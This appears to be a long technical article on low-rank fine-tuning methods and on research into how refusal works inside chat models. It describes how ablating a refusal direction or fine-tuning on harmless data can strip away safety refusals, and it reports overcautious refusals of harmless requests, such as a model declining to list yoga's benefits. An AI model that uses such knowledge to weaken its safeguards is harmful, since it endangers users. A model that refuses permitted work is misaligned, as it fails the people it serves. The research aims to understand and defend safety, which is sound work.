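A 4096 by 4096 matrix, a common size in models with 7 billion parameters, has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, A and B each have 16 × 4096 = 65,536 weights, so LoRA trains 131,072 weights, or 0.78% of the number in the full matrix. Rank 256 raises the share to 12.5%.

Most of the memory saving comes from the optimiser, because Adam stores two running averages for every parameter it trains and none for frozen ones. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues reduced training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. A saved rank-4 adapter for the query and value matrices took about 35 megabytes, so a company could store the original model and 100 customised versions in about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for 100 full copies.

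LoRA reduces computation by less than it reduces the number of trained weights. For an N by N matrix, one training step of full fine-tuning takes about N² multiplications to compute the output, N² to pass the gradient back to the input and N² to compute the gradient for the weights. LoRA skips the weight gradient calculation and adds 6Nr multiplications for the two thin matrices. For the matrix above, the total falls to 67% of the original. Actual speed depends on the software. Hu and colleagues measured 43.1 tokens per second per processor when training GPT-3 with LoRA, compared with 32.5 for full fine-tuning, but Biderman and colleagues found that standard implementations of LoRA tend to train more slowly than full fine-tuning at the same batch size.

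### Merging an adapter or switching it off

After training, a developer can compute W₀ + (α/r)BA once and store the result as an ordinary weight matrix. The merged model has the same size and speed as the original. A server can instead keep one copy of W₀ in memory with many separate adapters and apply a different one to each customer's requests. To switch an adapter off, the software skips the (α/r)BA term, and the model computes exactly what it did before training. Subtracting (α/r)BA from the merged weights undoes a merge, apart from rounding errors.

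Removing an adapter restores the model's original default behaviour, just as removing a system prompt does, so an adapter need not be any more permanent. Unlike a system prompt, an adapter takes up no room in the context and acts even when the context holds only the user's request. The change becomes permanent only if someone merges the adapter into the model's weights and distributes only the merged weights.

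### How one direction can change a default

Suppose a bank wants its assistant to decline requests unrelated to banking, and the whole model is a single matrix. The matrix takes three numbers as input, and the third is 1 for an unrelated request and 0 for a banking question. It outputs two scores, one for "refuse" and one for "comply".

| | Values |
|---|---|
| Input *x*, a request for a poem | (1, 2, 1) |
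| Original weights W₀ | "refuse" row (1, 0, 0); "comply" row (1, 1, 0) |
| Original scores W₀*x* | refuse 1, comply 3 |
| Adapter, with r = 1 and α = 1 | A = (0, 0, 1); B = (2, −2) as a column |
| Correction BA*x* | refuse +2, comply −2 |
| New scores | refuse 3, comply 1 |

With two options, the softmax depends only on the gap between the scores. The original gap is −2, so the probability of refusal is 1/(1 + e²), or 12%. The adapter adds 4 to the gap, which makes it +2 and raises the probability to 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%. For a banking question, the third input is 0, so A*x* is 0 and the refusal probability stays at 12%.

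In a larger model, let *u* be the direction in the output that raises the score for "refuse" relative to "comply". A rank-one update then changes the gap by

α(*u*·*b*)(*a*·*x*)

The vector *b* determines how strongly the update favours refusal, and *a* determines which requests it affects. If *a* matches a feature that all requests share, the model becomes less willing to answer requests of any kind. If *a* matches a feature found only in unrelated requests, the model gets better at separating them from banking questions.

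Overcoming a stronger default doesn't require a higher rank. Moving a refusal probability from 0.1% to 88% requires changing the gap by 8.9 instead of 4, which larger numbers in A or B can do. Rank matters when the desired behaviour depends on many unrelated features of the request, each with its own effect. The example also assumes that the input already contains a number marking unrelated requests. If no layer computes such a number, a single added direction at the output can't single out those requests, and training would have to build that feature in earlier layers.

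Like a rank-one update, a single prefix vector adds a fixed direction to an attention layer's output. A rank-one adapter is more flexible because the amount it adds can be negative or very large. On a query matrix, it also adds a multiple of (*a*·*x*_i)(*b*·W_K*x*_j) to the attention score between positions *i* and *j*, where W_K produces the keys. But a default that needs only a shift in one direction may not require this flexibility, so prompting may be enough to change it.

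Some real tasks need very little rank. With adapters on the query and value matrices of GPT-3, Hu and colleagues scored 73.4% on database queries at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64. On MultiNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the scores were 91.3% and 91.4%. In GPT-3's 48th layer, they found that the adapter mainly strengthened directions that the original weights already contained but did not emphasise. At rank 4, it strengthened them by a factor of about 21. Neither task involves refusal, and Hu and colleagues did not expect low ranks to suffice everywhere. For example, a task in a language absent from pretraining could well need a full-rank update.

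### Storing the frozen weights in four bits

LoRA still has to keep the frozen weights in memory. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) reduced the memory they need by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. Ordinary 16-bit fine-tuning of the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model takes more than 780 gigabytes. That is 12 bytes per parameter, for example 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient and 8 for Adam's two averages. At 4 bits, or half a byte, each, the weights take 32.5 gigabytes.

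Four bits can distinguish only 16 values. The software splits the weights into blocks of 64, divides each block by its largest absolute value and rounds every result to the nearest of 16 fixed levels. Trained weights roughly follow a normal curve, so Dettmers and colleagues placed the levels closer together near zero, where most weights lie. Each block also needs a 32-bit scaling constant, which adds 0.5 bits per weight, or 4.1 gigabytes. Compressing the constants reduces this to 0.127 bits per weight, or 1.0 gigabyte. The weights and constants then take up 33.5 gigabytes, which leaves room on a 48-gigabyte processor for the adapter, its optimiser and the intermediate results of training.

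During training, the software converts the stored weights back to 16 bits for each multiplication and adds the output of a 16-bit adapter. Gradients pass through the 4-bit weights but change only A and B. In one example with a 7-billion-parameter model, the adapter took 26 megabytes and the stored model took 5,048. Adding adapters to every layer therefore takes little extra memory, and Dettmers and colleagues found it necessary for matching full fine-tuning.

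On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, LLaMA models of 7 to 65 billion parameters averaged 53.1% after QLoRA and 53.0% after 16-bit LoRA. Dettmers and colleagues did not fully fine-tune the larger LLaMA models, so at that size the result shows only that storing weights in 4 bits makes little difference to accuracy compared with 16-bit LoRA. The effect on refusals has to be tested separately, because rounding changes every weight slightly before training begins. A fair test of a QLoRA adapter compares the 4-bit model with and without the adapter, so that effects of rounding aren't mistaken for effects of training.

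Dettmers and colleagues also trained a chat model, Guanaco, on about 9,000 conversations. It sometimes refused harmless requests for no apparent reason, including one to reverse the words in a sentence. They gave this as an example and did not measure how often the model refused harmless requests.

### Where other small adapters act

LoRA has difficulty changing the direction and the size of a weight vector independently, as Liu and colleagues reported when they introduced DoRA, or weight-decomposed low-rank adaptation, in 2024. DoRA separates the two. It divides each column of W₀ + BA by its length and multiplies the result by a trained number:

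W = *m* (W₀ + BA) / ‖W₀ + BA‖

Each entry of the vector *m* starts as the length of the corresponding column of W₀, so the model again starts unchanged. Training adjusts A, B and *m*, and the developer can merge the result into a single matrix afterwards.

An older design, from Houlsby and colleagues in 2019, leaves the original matrices as they are and inserts new layers after the attention block and after the MLP. Each inserted layer reduces its input to a few numbers, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result and adds it to the input:

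*x* + W_up f(W_down *x* + *c*₁) + *c*₂

Training adjusts the two thin matrices, the constants *c*₁ and *c*₂, and the small normalisation layers nearby. Without the function f, this would be a low-rank update much like LoRA. The function lets the layer respond to a feature only above some threshold, but no single matrix can then reproduce the layer's effect, so the developer can't merge the layer into the model's existing weights. The extra layers have to run one after another, which adds delay. Hu and colleagues measured a delay of 30% for a single short input to GPT-2 and 3% for a batch of 32 longer ones.

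Of these methods, IA³, from *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022), trains the fewest parameters. It learns three vectors in each transformer block and multiplies them elementwise with the attention keys, the attention values and the MLP's hidden activations. Every entry starts at one, as *PEFT-Ref* (2023) notes, so the model starts unchanged. Training can then strengthen or suppress what the model already computes at those points, but it can't combine the numbers in new ways. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023) reports that on the 3-billion-parameter model T0-3B, IA³ trained about 0.02% of the parameters and outperformed LoRA, which trained 16 times as many. If changing a default behaviour only requires strengthening or weakening an existing tendency, IA³ should be able to do it.

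The counts below are for a model with vectors of length 4,096 and an MLP 11,008 wide, the dimensions of Llama-2-7B.

| Method | Trained parameters | Can merge? |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 16,777,216 per square matrix | Not needed |
| LoRA or QLoRA, rank 16 | 131,072 per square matrix | Yes |
| DoRA, rank 16 | 135,168 per square matrix | Yes |
| Inserted layer, width 16 | 135,184 per layer, plus normalisation | No |
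| IA³ | 19,200 per transformer block | Yes, for keys and values |

### Whether a small update is enough

The case for training so few parameters rests on intrinsic dimension. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, restricted fine-tuning to a random slice of the space of all possible weights. With θ₀ for the original weights as one long list, they trained only the short vector *z* in

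θ = θ₀ + P*z*

where P is a fixed random projection. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest length of *z* that gives nearly the full performance, usually 90% of it. For MRPC, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, 200 numbers were enough for a model called RoBERTa. Larger models tended to need fewer numbers than smaller ones.

This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the 90% criterion requires only about 82% accuracy on MRPC. Full fine-tuning of a large RoBERTa reaches about 91%, and a model that always answers "yes" is right about two thirds of the time, since about two thirds of the pairs are paraphrases. The experiment still shows that a very small set of possible changes can contain good solutions for a two-way decision. Refusing or complying is also a two-way decision, so a similar result is plausible for refusals, but there is less reason to expect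 that a model could learn to program through changes to only 200 numbers.

In 2024, Biderman and colleagues tested harder tasks by training Llama-2-7B on programming and mathematics, using either up to 20 billion tokens of raw text or question-and-answer sets of 73 to 103 million tokens. They adapted every layer at ranks 16, 64 and 256 and searched for the best learning rate for each method. The table gives the best scores for the rank-256 adapter and full fine-tuning.

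| Training data | Test | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw code | Programming | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Code questions and answers | Programming | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| Raw mathematical text | School mathematics | 20.3% | 29.3% |
| Mathematics questions and answers | School mathematics | 63.4% | 64.2% |

At the more usual rank of 16, LoRA reached only 35.8% on programming after four passes through the code questions. But on a general mixture of chat and other instructions, even lower ranks matched full fine-tuning. A developer trying to change refusals would use data more like this mixture than like 20 billion tokens of code.

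LoRA also did less damage to other abilities than full fine-tuning did. After training on the code questions, Llama-2-7B averaged 50.9% on three tests of common sense and science with a rank-64 adapter and 41.4% with full fine-tuning. After training on mathematics, the difference nearly vanished at rank 256. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports that, in instruction tuning, LoRA changes a model's token probabilities less than full fine-tuning does. None of these tests measured refusals.

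To explain the gaps on code, Biderman and colleagues measured the rank of ΔW, the change that full fine-tuning makes to the weights. After training on raw code, capturing 90% of the variation in ΔW took 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter. This doesn't show that the task needed such a high rank, because they found a similar pattern after adding small random noise to a weight matrix. They also note that a low-rank solution may exist even if full fine-tuning doesn't find it. Training on raw text is also very different from training on a few hundred examples of what to refuse.

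### Different weights behind the same score

Two fine-tuned models can score the same on the training task and still differ in other ways. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) examined this with singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into independent directions and ranks them by how strongly the matrix acts along each. They compared the strongest directions after fine-tuning with all the directions before it. They call a new direction an "intruder dimension" if it closely resembles none of the old ones.

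LoRA produced many intruder dimensions, and full fine-tuning produced almost none among the ten strongest directions of each matrix. The update in the bank example shows how intruder dimensions can arise. If *b* and *a* differ greatly from the strong directions of W₀, adding a large enough multiple of *b**a*ᵀ to W₀ creates a strong new direction. Full fine-tuning instead spreads many small changes across the existing directions.

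Shuttleworth and colleagues then tested whether the intruders caused forgetting. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics at rank 256, they shrank the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its size. Test accuracy fell by 0.1%, while the damage to the model's predictions on pretraining text fell by a third. Shrinking ordinary directions of similar strength increased the damage. Much of the forgetting therefore came from parts of the update that contributed little to the new task.

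LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning in these experiments, even when both did equally well on the new task. However, it forgot more at high learning rates. It also did worse when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, merging each adapter before starting the next, because each task added its own intruder dimensions. A developer who repeatedly updates a refusal policy this way could have the same problem. Keeping the adapters separate or training one new adapter from the original weights would avoid this.

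### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

Thinking Machines' September 2025 experiments explain much of the disagreement among earlier results. Thinking Machines trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512, tuned the learning rate separately for each condition, and measured loss instead of test scores. LoRA learned as fast as full fine-tuning and reached the same final loss if the adapters covered all layers, especially the MLPs, and had enough parameters for the amount of information in the training data. Even then, LoRA sometimes fell behind with large batches.

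A rough calculation shows when the second condition holds. A language model's loss is typically about one bit per token, so it has at most about that much to memorise from each token. Earlier research found that networks can store about two bits per parameter. A rank-256 adapter on all layers of Llama-3.1-8B has 0.7 billion parameters, enough for about 1.4 billion bits. Twenty billion tokens of raw code could contain up to 20 billion bits, so it is unsurprising that Biderman and colleagues' adapters fell behind on it.

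Datasets for changing refusals are tiny by comparison. By the same estimate, a thousand examples with 100-token replies contain about 100,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter on the same model has 3 million parameters, enough to store about 6 million bits. Capacity is therefore very unlikely to stop LoRA from learning a refusal policy. However, an adapter with room to memorise every example may do so instead of learning a policy that carries over to new requests.

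Thinking Machines found a similar margin in reinforcement learning, where rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning. Each attempt at a problem gives one reward, which carries about one bit, so 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each provide about 320,000 bits.

The learning rate can also create an apparent difference between the methods, because using the same rate for both would handicap one of them. Across 14 Llama and Qwen models, the best rate for LoRA was 9.8 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, and Thinking Machines suggest about 15 times for very short runs. Tastan et al. (2026) try to remove some of this tuning with *LoFT*, which makes the optimiser's running averages for an adapter mimic those of full fine-tuning. They report a substantially smaller gap between the two methods.

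In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained models with 400 million parameters to label user prompts as safe or unsafe. They used 29,095 labelled prompts and repeated most conditions 15 times with different random seeds. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on safe prompts and the accuracy on unsafe ones. They decided before the runs to treat results as equivalent if the difference was reliably within two percentage points.

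Alderete and colleagues found that, with conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 2.1 points on an encoder, a model that reads a whole text at once and does not write replies. They then tried six learning rates for each method on separate data. LoRA rose to 84.4% and full fine-tuning fell to 84.1%, close enough to meet the test for equivalence. They did not repeat the search on the decoder, a model that generates text, where full fine-tuning had led by about 2.7 points.

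On the decoder, changing the training examples closed the gap instead. When each target included a one-sentence reason after the label, LoRA improved by 4.0 points and matched full fine-tuning at about 82.6%. An irrelevant sentence of the same length did not help. Because the model produced its label before the reason, the reason must have improved what the model learned in training rather than guided its answer at test time. For a developer with a fixed set of decisions, adding reasons to the examples may therefore matter more than choosing between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

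### Trained adapters against prompted models

Hu and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with prompting. GPT-3 scored 40.6% on MultiNLI when prompted with six worked examples, where guessing among the three answers would give about 33%. Full fine-tuning raised the score to 89.5%. But the fine-tuned model was trained on about 393,000 examples, so the gap reflects the amount of data as well as the method.

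A soft prompt trained on the larger set gives a fairer comparison. With it, GPT-3 scored 88.6% on MultiNLI, less than a point below full fine-tuning and about three points below the best LoRA result. On database queries, it scored 63.1%, against 73.8% for full fine-tuning. Training the prompt on the same data therefore removed almost all of full fine-tuning's advantage on MultiNLI, but a substantial advantage remained on database queries, which require writing in a formal language. A decision about refusal is more like MultiNLI, which has only three possible answers.

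Alderete and colleagues compared their trained classifiers with Ministral 3 8B, which they prompted but did not train further, and found that the prompted model could do better on unfamiliar requests. On new prompts from the same source as the training data, every trained model scored above the 8B model's 76.8% when both gave only a verdict. But the trained models wrongly flagged 27% to 66% of the harmless but suspicious-looking prompts in OR-Bench as unsafe, compared with 2% to 3% for the 8B model. The 8B model also did better on a set of adversarial prompts.

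Among the decoders that generated their verdicts after LoRA training, false alarms on OR-Bench fell from 66% to 29% when the training examples included a reason. That was still more than ten times the rate of the prompted model, Ministral. Ministral is about 20 times larger than the trained models, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from that of size. The training data may also have contributed to the false alarms, since 59% of its prompts were unsafe.

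## Where refusal sits inside a model and what fine-tuning does to it

Real chat models contain something like the number that marked unrelated requests in the bank example. They first form an internal representation that differs between harmful and harmless requests. That representation makes refusal more likely, and the first few tokens of the reply then largely determine whether the model refuses or answers. Fine-tuning can change any of these steps.

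Researchers study the steps through hidden states, the vectors that each layer passes to the next at every token position. Some only read them, for example by training a simple classifier (a probe) to tell from a hidden state whether a request is harmful. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the evidence is correlational because the model may not use that information. Other researchers change a hidden state, either by adding a vector to it (steering) or by replacing it with a hidden state from another run (activation patching). If the reply changes, the evidence is causal, at least for that model and the point where the hidden state was changed.

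### Recognising harm without refusing

Chat software adds a few special tokens after the user's message to mark where the reply should begin. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared hidden states at the last token of the message with those at the last token of the whole prompt. The requests they tested included harmful ones that models accepted and harmless ones that models refused. Harmful requests tended to cluster together at the end of the message whether or not the model accepted them, while at the end of the prompt, requests clustered by whether the model went on to refuse them.

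To get causal evidence, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Steering the model towards refusing should favour "No", while steering it towards judging the request harmful should favour "Certainly". On harmless requests, steering along the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Without the added question, either kind of steering made models refuse the same requests.

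Zhao and colleagues also found that the harm signal stayed largely unchanged in models fine-tuned to accept harmful requests. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) likewise found that damaged models still separated harmful from harmless prompts, but that base models without any safety training did so nearly as well. The surviving signal therefore comes mostly from pretraining and isn't evidence that any safety training survived.

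The model's internal signal of harm persists while it writes. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally open a reply into the middle of longer and longer answers. Probes at those tokens separated harmful from harmless content more clearly as the answer grew, and much better than probes at the answer's last token. So a model can carry a clear signal of harm and still continue a harmful answer. *HARC* (2026) fine-tunes models to tie the harm and refusal directions together, and reports better safety with no loss of general ability.

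### One refusal direction or many

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found that refusal in each depended on a single direction in the model's activations. Removing this direction made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones, and a Gemma model declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Because both results come from interventions on the direction, they show that it has a causal effect on refusal.

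Later work has kept the causal result but dropped the idea that the direction is unique. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues showed in 2025 that families of directions can control refusal. Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for 11 sets of requests, from help with crime to questions too incomplete to answer. The cosine similarity between two directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Yet steering along any of them had almost the same effect. Refusals of harmful requests and false refusals rose together, and the choice of direction mainly changed how the model worded its refusal.

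Like the system prompts that Gupta and Tanwisuth tested, steering therefore mainly changes how readily a model refuses and has little effect on how well it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. The safety direction also doesn't account for every refusal. When Joad and colleagues suppressed it, refusals on safety grounds nearly vanished, but models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities.

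*Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) found that the refusal direction rotated during ordinary instruction tuning in all three models tested, with the most rotation early in training. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) measured how strongly hidden states pointed along the original refusal direction in Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that accepts speech and text. In one late layer, the value fell from about 310 to 37 after training on harmless audio, and to 42 after training on transcripts of the same samples. But the model trained on transcripts complied with more harmful requests (16.4% compared with 9.4%) despite its slightly higher value. These measurements are correlational, and *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that the length and angle of a direction do not establish its causal role.

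Refusal training may also build on components the model already uses. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) trained models on two copying tasks, then taught them to refuse one. Patching showed that refusal ran through the components that mattered most for the original tasks. When both tasks shared those components, the model also tended to refuse the one it should have done. False refusals in chat models could have a similar cause, though copying is far simpler than what people ask an assistant to do.

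### The first tokens of the reply

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared Gemma and Llama-2 models with and without safety training and found that the training mainly affected the first few tokens of a reply.

Suppose, for example, that a model opens its reply to a harmful request with a refusal phrase 95% of the time. It completes the refusal in 99% of those cases, and refuses in only 2% of the replies that open helpfully. Its refusal rate is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.02, or 94%. If fine-tuning cuts the share of replies that open with a refusal phrase from 95% to 10% and changes nothing else, the refusal rate falls to 12%. Ordinary training examples nearly always open by answering, so fine-tuning on them could plausibly have this effect even if none of them is harmful.

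The dependence on opening tokens comes from the usual training methods, and different training can reduce it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies with a staged version. With the staged version, average suppression at token positions 20 to 100 of unsafe replies rose from 3.3 to 9.0 across three models.

### How 100 harmless examples can break refusal

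In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of why ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusal. They argue that pretraining builds the representations of harm and safety training mainly adds a route from those representations to a refusal. The route depends on only a few directions in the weights, so a small, untargeted change can disrupt it.

Their evidence starts with Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a model's output is to small changes in its weights. For each harmful request, let *g* be the gradient of the log probability of a refusal with respect to the weights. Then

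F = average of *gg*ᵀ over the requests

For a small step *v* in the weights, *v*ᵀF*v* is approximately the average squared change in the log probability of refusing. The largest eigenvalue of F, which Guo, Chen and colleagues call sharpness, measures the sensitivity along the most sensitive direction.

Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradients for two requests are (3, 0.2) and (3, −0.2). F then has 9 and 0.04 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A step of 0.1 in the first weight gives an average squared change of 0.09, while the same step in the second gives 0.0004. Almost any random change to this model therefore affects refusals mainly through the first weight.

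Guo, Chen and colleagues computed F for each weight matrix, using 100 harmful requests with refusals as targets and 100 science questions with correct answers as targets. Before any extra safety training, the top direction accounted for 49% of the measured total for refusals and 27% for science. Extra safety training then reduced the sharpness for refusals roughly 100-fold in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, sharpness in the last layer's MLP output matrix rose 11.2-fold for refusals, compared with about 1.2-fold for science questions in a parallel experiment.

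The way sharpness is measured explains part of this pattern. The gradient for a token shrinks as its probability approaches one, so teaching a model to refuse lowers the sharpness for refusals, and any loss of refusals raises it again. The 11-fold rise may therefore partly result from the loss of refusals rather than cause it. The rise's concentration in the last layers is more informative, but still only a correlation.

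The behavioural results are clearer. Guo, Chen and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each in its original form and after extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples. They fine-tuned every version on general instructions with no harmful requests or refusals. The table shows the share of unsafe replies to HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, averaged over two runs.

| Model, extra safety examples | Before | Full fine-tuning, 100 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
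|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama, 256 | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| Llama, 10,000 | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen, none | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen, 256 | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% | 21.2% |
| Qwen, 10,000 | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even without examples whose gradients conflict with safety training, though such examples can make the damage worse. Earlier work had blamed these examples. Guo, Chen and colleagues tested that explanation by fine-tuning Llama on the 100 examples that conflicted least, chosen using two published ranking methods, and unsafe replies still reached 53% to 71%.

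They argue that general ability survives because it is spread more widely across the weights than refusal is, so a change that blocks the narrow route to refusal disturbs only a small part of what the model knows. Full fine-tuning still considerably reduced Llama's general ability. The original model's MMLU score fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, losing almost a third of its margin over the 25% expected from guessing. Qwen's score fell less, from 74.3% to 69.7%. The clearest example of refusal weakening while general ability survives is the LoRA run on the Llama version with 256 extra safety examples, where unsafe replies rose from 0% to 24.5% while MMLU went up by a point.

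To look for where refusal breaks down, Guo, Chen and colleagues applied the model's output matrix to the hidden state after each layer, which shows the words that layer favours. In the fine-tuned model, the scores of refusal words still rose through the later layers, but those of compliance words rose earlier and higher. This evidence is correlational, so they also copied hidden states between the safe and fine-tuned models at the position where the reply begins. Copying the final layer's hidden state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of refusal words' lead over compliance words, and copying in the other direction removed that lead.

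The patching is causal evidence, but it does little to locate the damage. Only a normalisation step and the output matrix come after the final layer, so copying that layer's hidden state copies nearly everything that determines the next token, wherever in the model it was computed. In a Llama model with a different kind of damage, Lee and colleagues restored refusals by patching a middle layer throughout the reply. Their result is consistent with the general idea of a broken route but casts doubt on whether the break is in the last layer.

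Ten safety examples were enough to repair a model fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples, bringing unsafe replies back to 0%, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples. According to the routing account, the model still represents harm, so the repair only has to reconnect that representation to refusal. Starting each reply with a fixed apology, without changing the weights, cut unsafe replies from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama version with 256 safety examples and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the one with 10,000.

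The apology result confirms that the opening tokens matter, but a model could follow an apology with a refusal without representing harm. Guo, Chen and colleagues tested the repaired models' general ability but not how often they refused harmless requests. A model that had learned from ten examples to refuse almost everything would also score 0% on HEx-PHI.

LoRA slowed the damage considerably (see table), but its protection weakened with more data, especially in Llama. Guo, Chen and colleagues attribute this protection to LoRA's restricted update, which limits changes in the sensitive directions. Some of it may also come from slower learning, because they gave LoRA only four times the learning rate of full fine-tuning, well below the ratio that Thinking Machines found best. Comparing the two methods at equal performance on the harmless data would distinguish between these explanations.

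### Refusing from ignorance and refusing for safety

Models also decline questions they can't answer. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, examined whether these refusals use the same mechanism as safety refusals. They built 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. A set might ask for the phone number of a fictional person, which no one could know, and for the number of a real private individual, which the model should withhold. The other two prompts were nearly identical but had acceptable answers, and served as controls. They kept only sets on which all six test models refused and answered as intended.

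For both safety and knowledge refusals, Son and colleagues computed the average shift in hidden states from the control prompts to the refused prompts. The two shifts share much of their direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. A probe trained on safety refusals was 80% to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where chance is 50%. Signals specific to each kind of refusal appeared mainly in the last layers. The shared direction favoured words such as "sorry", while the safety side of the difference between the two shifts favoured words such as "illegal" and "privacy".

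Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason. Most of the evidence for this is correlational, though they also steered models along both directions. Steering generally increased refusals, but the effect was strong in Llama and small in Gemma.

Son and colleagues fine-tuned three models on two datasets, one that teaches a model to refuse unanswerable questions and one that teaches it to refuse unsafe requests without refusing safe ones. The order of the datasets had a large effect on false refusals. The table shows false refusals on the harmless prompts in XSTest.

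| Model | Original | Knowledge, then safety | Safety, then knowledge | Both mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 26.4% | 15.2% | 74.8% | 16.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 18.2% | 65.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.8% | 32.4% | 84.2% | 35.8% |

Training on safety first also hurt general ability. Llama scored 46.6% on MMLU in that order and 61.8% in the reverse order. Mixing the datasets kept false refusals low, but the MMLU score was 55.4%.

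The last dataset may have the most influence, but that doesn't explain all the results. Knowledge training alone raised Llama's false refusals to 59.6%, and safety training alone lowered them to 12.4%. When Llama received both, its rate rose or fell in line with whichever came last. But Gemma falsely refused 79.6% of the time after safety training alone, compared with 32.4% when knowledge training came first. A developer who teaches an assistant to admit ignorance should check whether it has also begun to refuse harmless requests.

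### Training only the parts linked to refusal

If refusal depends on a small part of a model, a developer might train only that part. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tried this in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal* to make models refuse more. For each of five categories of request, including crime and legal advice, they estimated which MLP output channels most affected whether a reply resembled a refusal. They then changed only those channels, which make up under 5% of the model's parameters.

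The restricted edit raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusals of crime requests from 42.2% to 83.6%, and its refusals of harmless prompts from 1.2% to 2.6%. Training the same kind of matrices without the restriction raised them to 86.0% and 15.4%. Both edits made the model more willing to refuse. Its ability to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, measured by d′, rose from 2.06 to 2.92 after the restricted edit, but only to 2.10 after the unrestricted one.

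Kasliwal and colleagues tested whether the choice of channels mattered by repeating the edit on the channels they had ranked least relevant. In Llama, harmful refusals then averaged 45% over the five categories, compared with 65% for the chosen channels. In Gemma-3-4B, the averages were 65% and 69%. Even in Llama, the least relevant channels gave a d′ of 2.64 for crime, well above the unrestricted edit. Much of the benefit may therefore come from changing few weights, regardless of which ones. The edits are causal interventions, but the evidence that they act on the mechanism of refusal is weaker, and all the results come from a single random seed.

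The edits also distinguished less well between categories than between harmful and harmless prompts. After the edit for crime, Llama refused 100% of a separate set of prompts about legal advice, up from 65%. The channels chosen for different categories overlapped heavily, which would explain why an edit for one category affected another. A hospital that wanted more refusals about crime and frank answers about drug doses would need to test both.

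### Whether low dimension means a small adapter is enough

Refusal depends on a few directions in hidden states, but that doesn't by itself show that a small adapter can change it. A direction describes what the model computes for a request, whereas an adapter changes weights, and the weights needed to produce that direction for the right requests could be spread over many layers. *CSULoRA* (2026), which corrects adapters using an estimated "safety subspace" of the weights, warns that such a subspace is only a proxy and may contain changes unrelated to safety.

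Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, trained three reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on harmful requests paired with refusals. Rank-1 adapters on the MLPs made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and preserved much more of their reasoning ability. Higher ranks did no better overall on the 14-billion-parameter model. This is causal evidence that a very small adapter can add refusals.

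Full fine-tuning made a much more complex change. Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured the change's stable rank, which is the sum of the squared strengths of all its directions divided by the squared strength of the strongest one. It was about 40 to 100 in most layers. This supports Biderman and colleagues' caution that a low-rank solution may exist even when full fine-tuning doesn't produce one.

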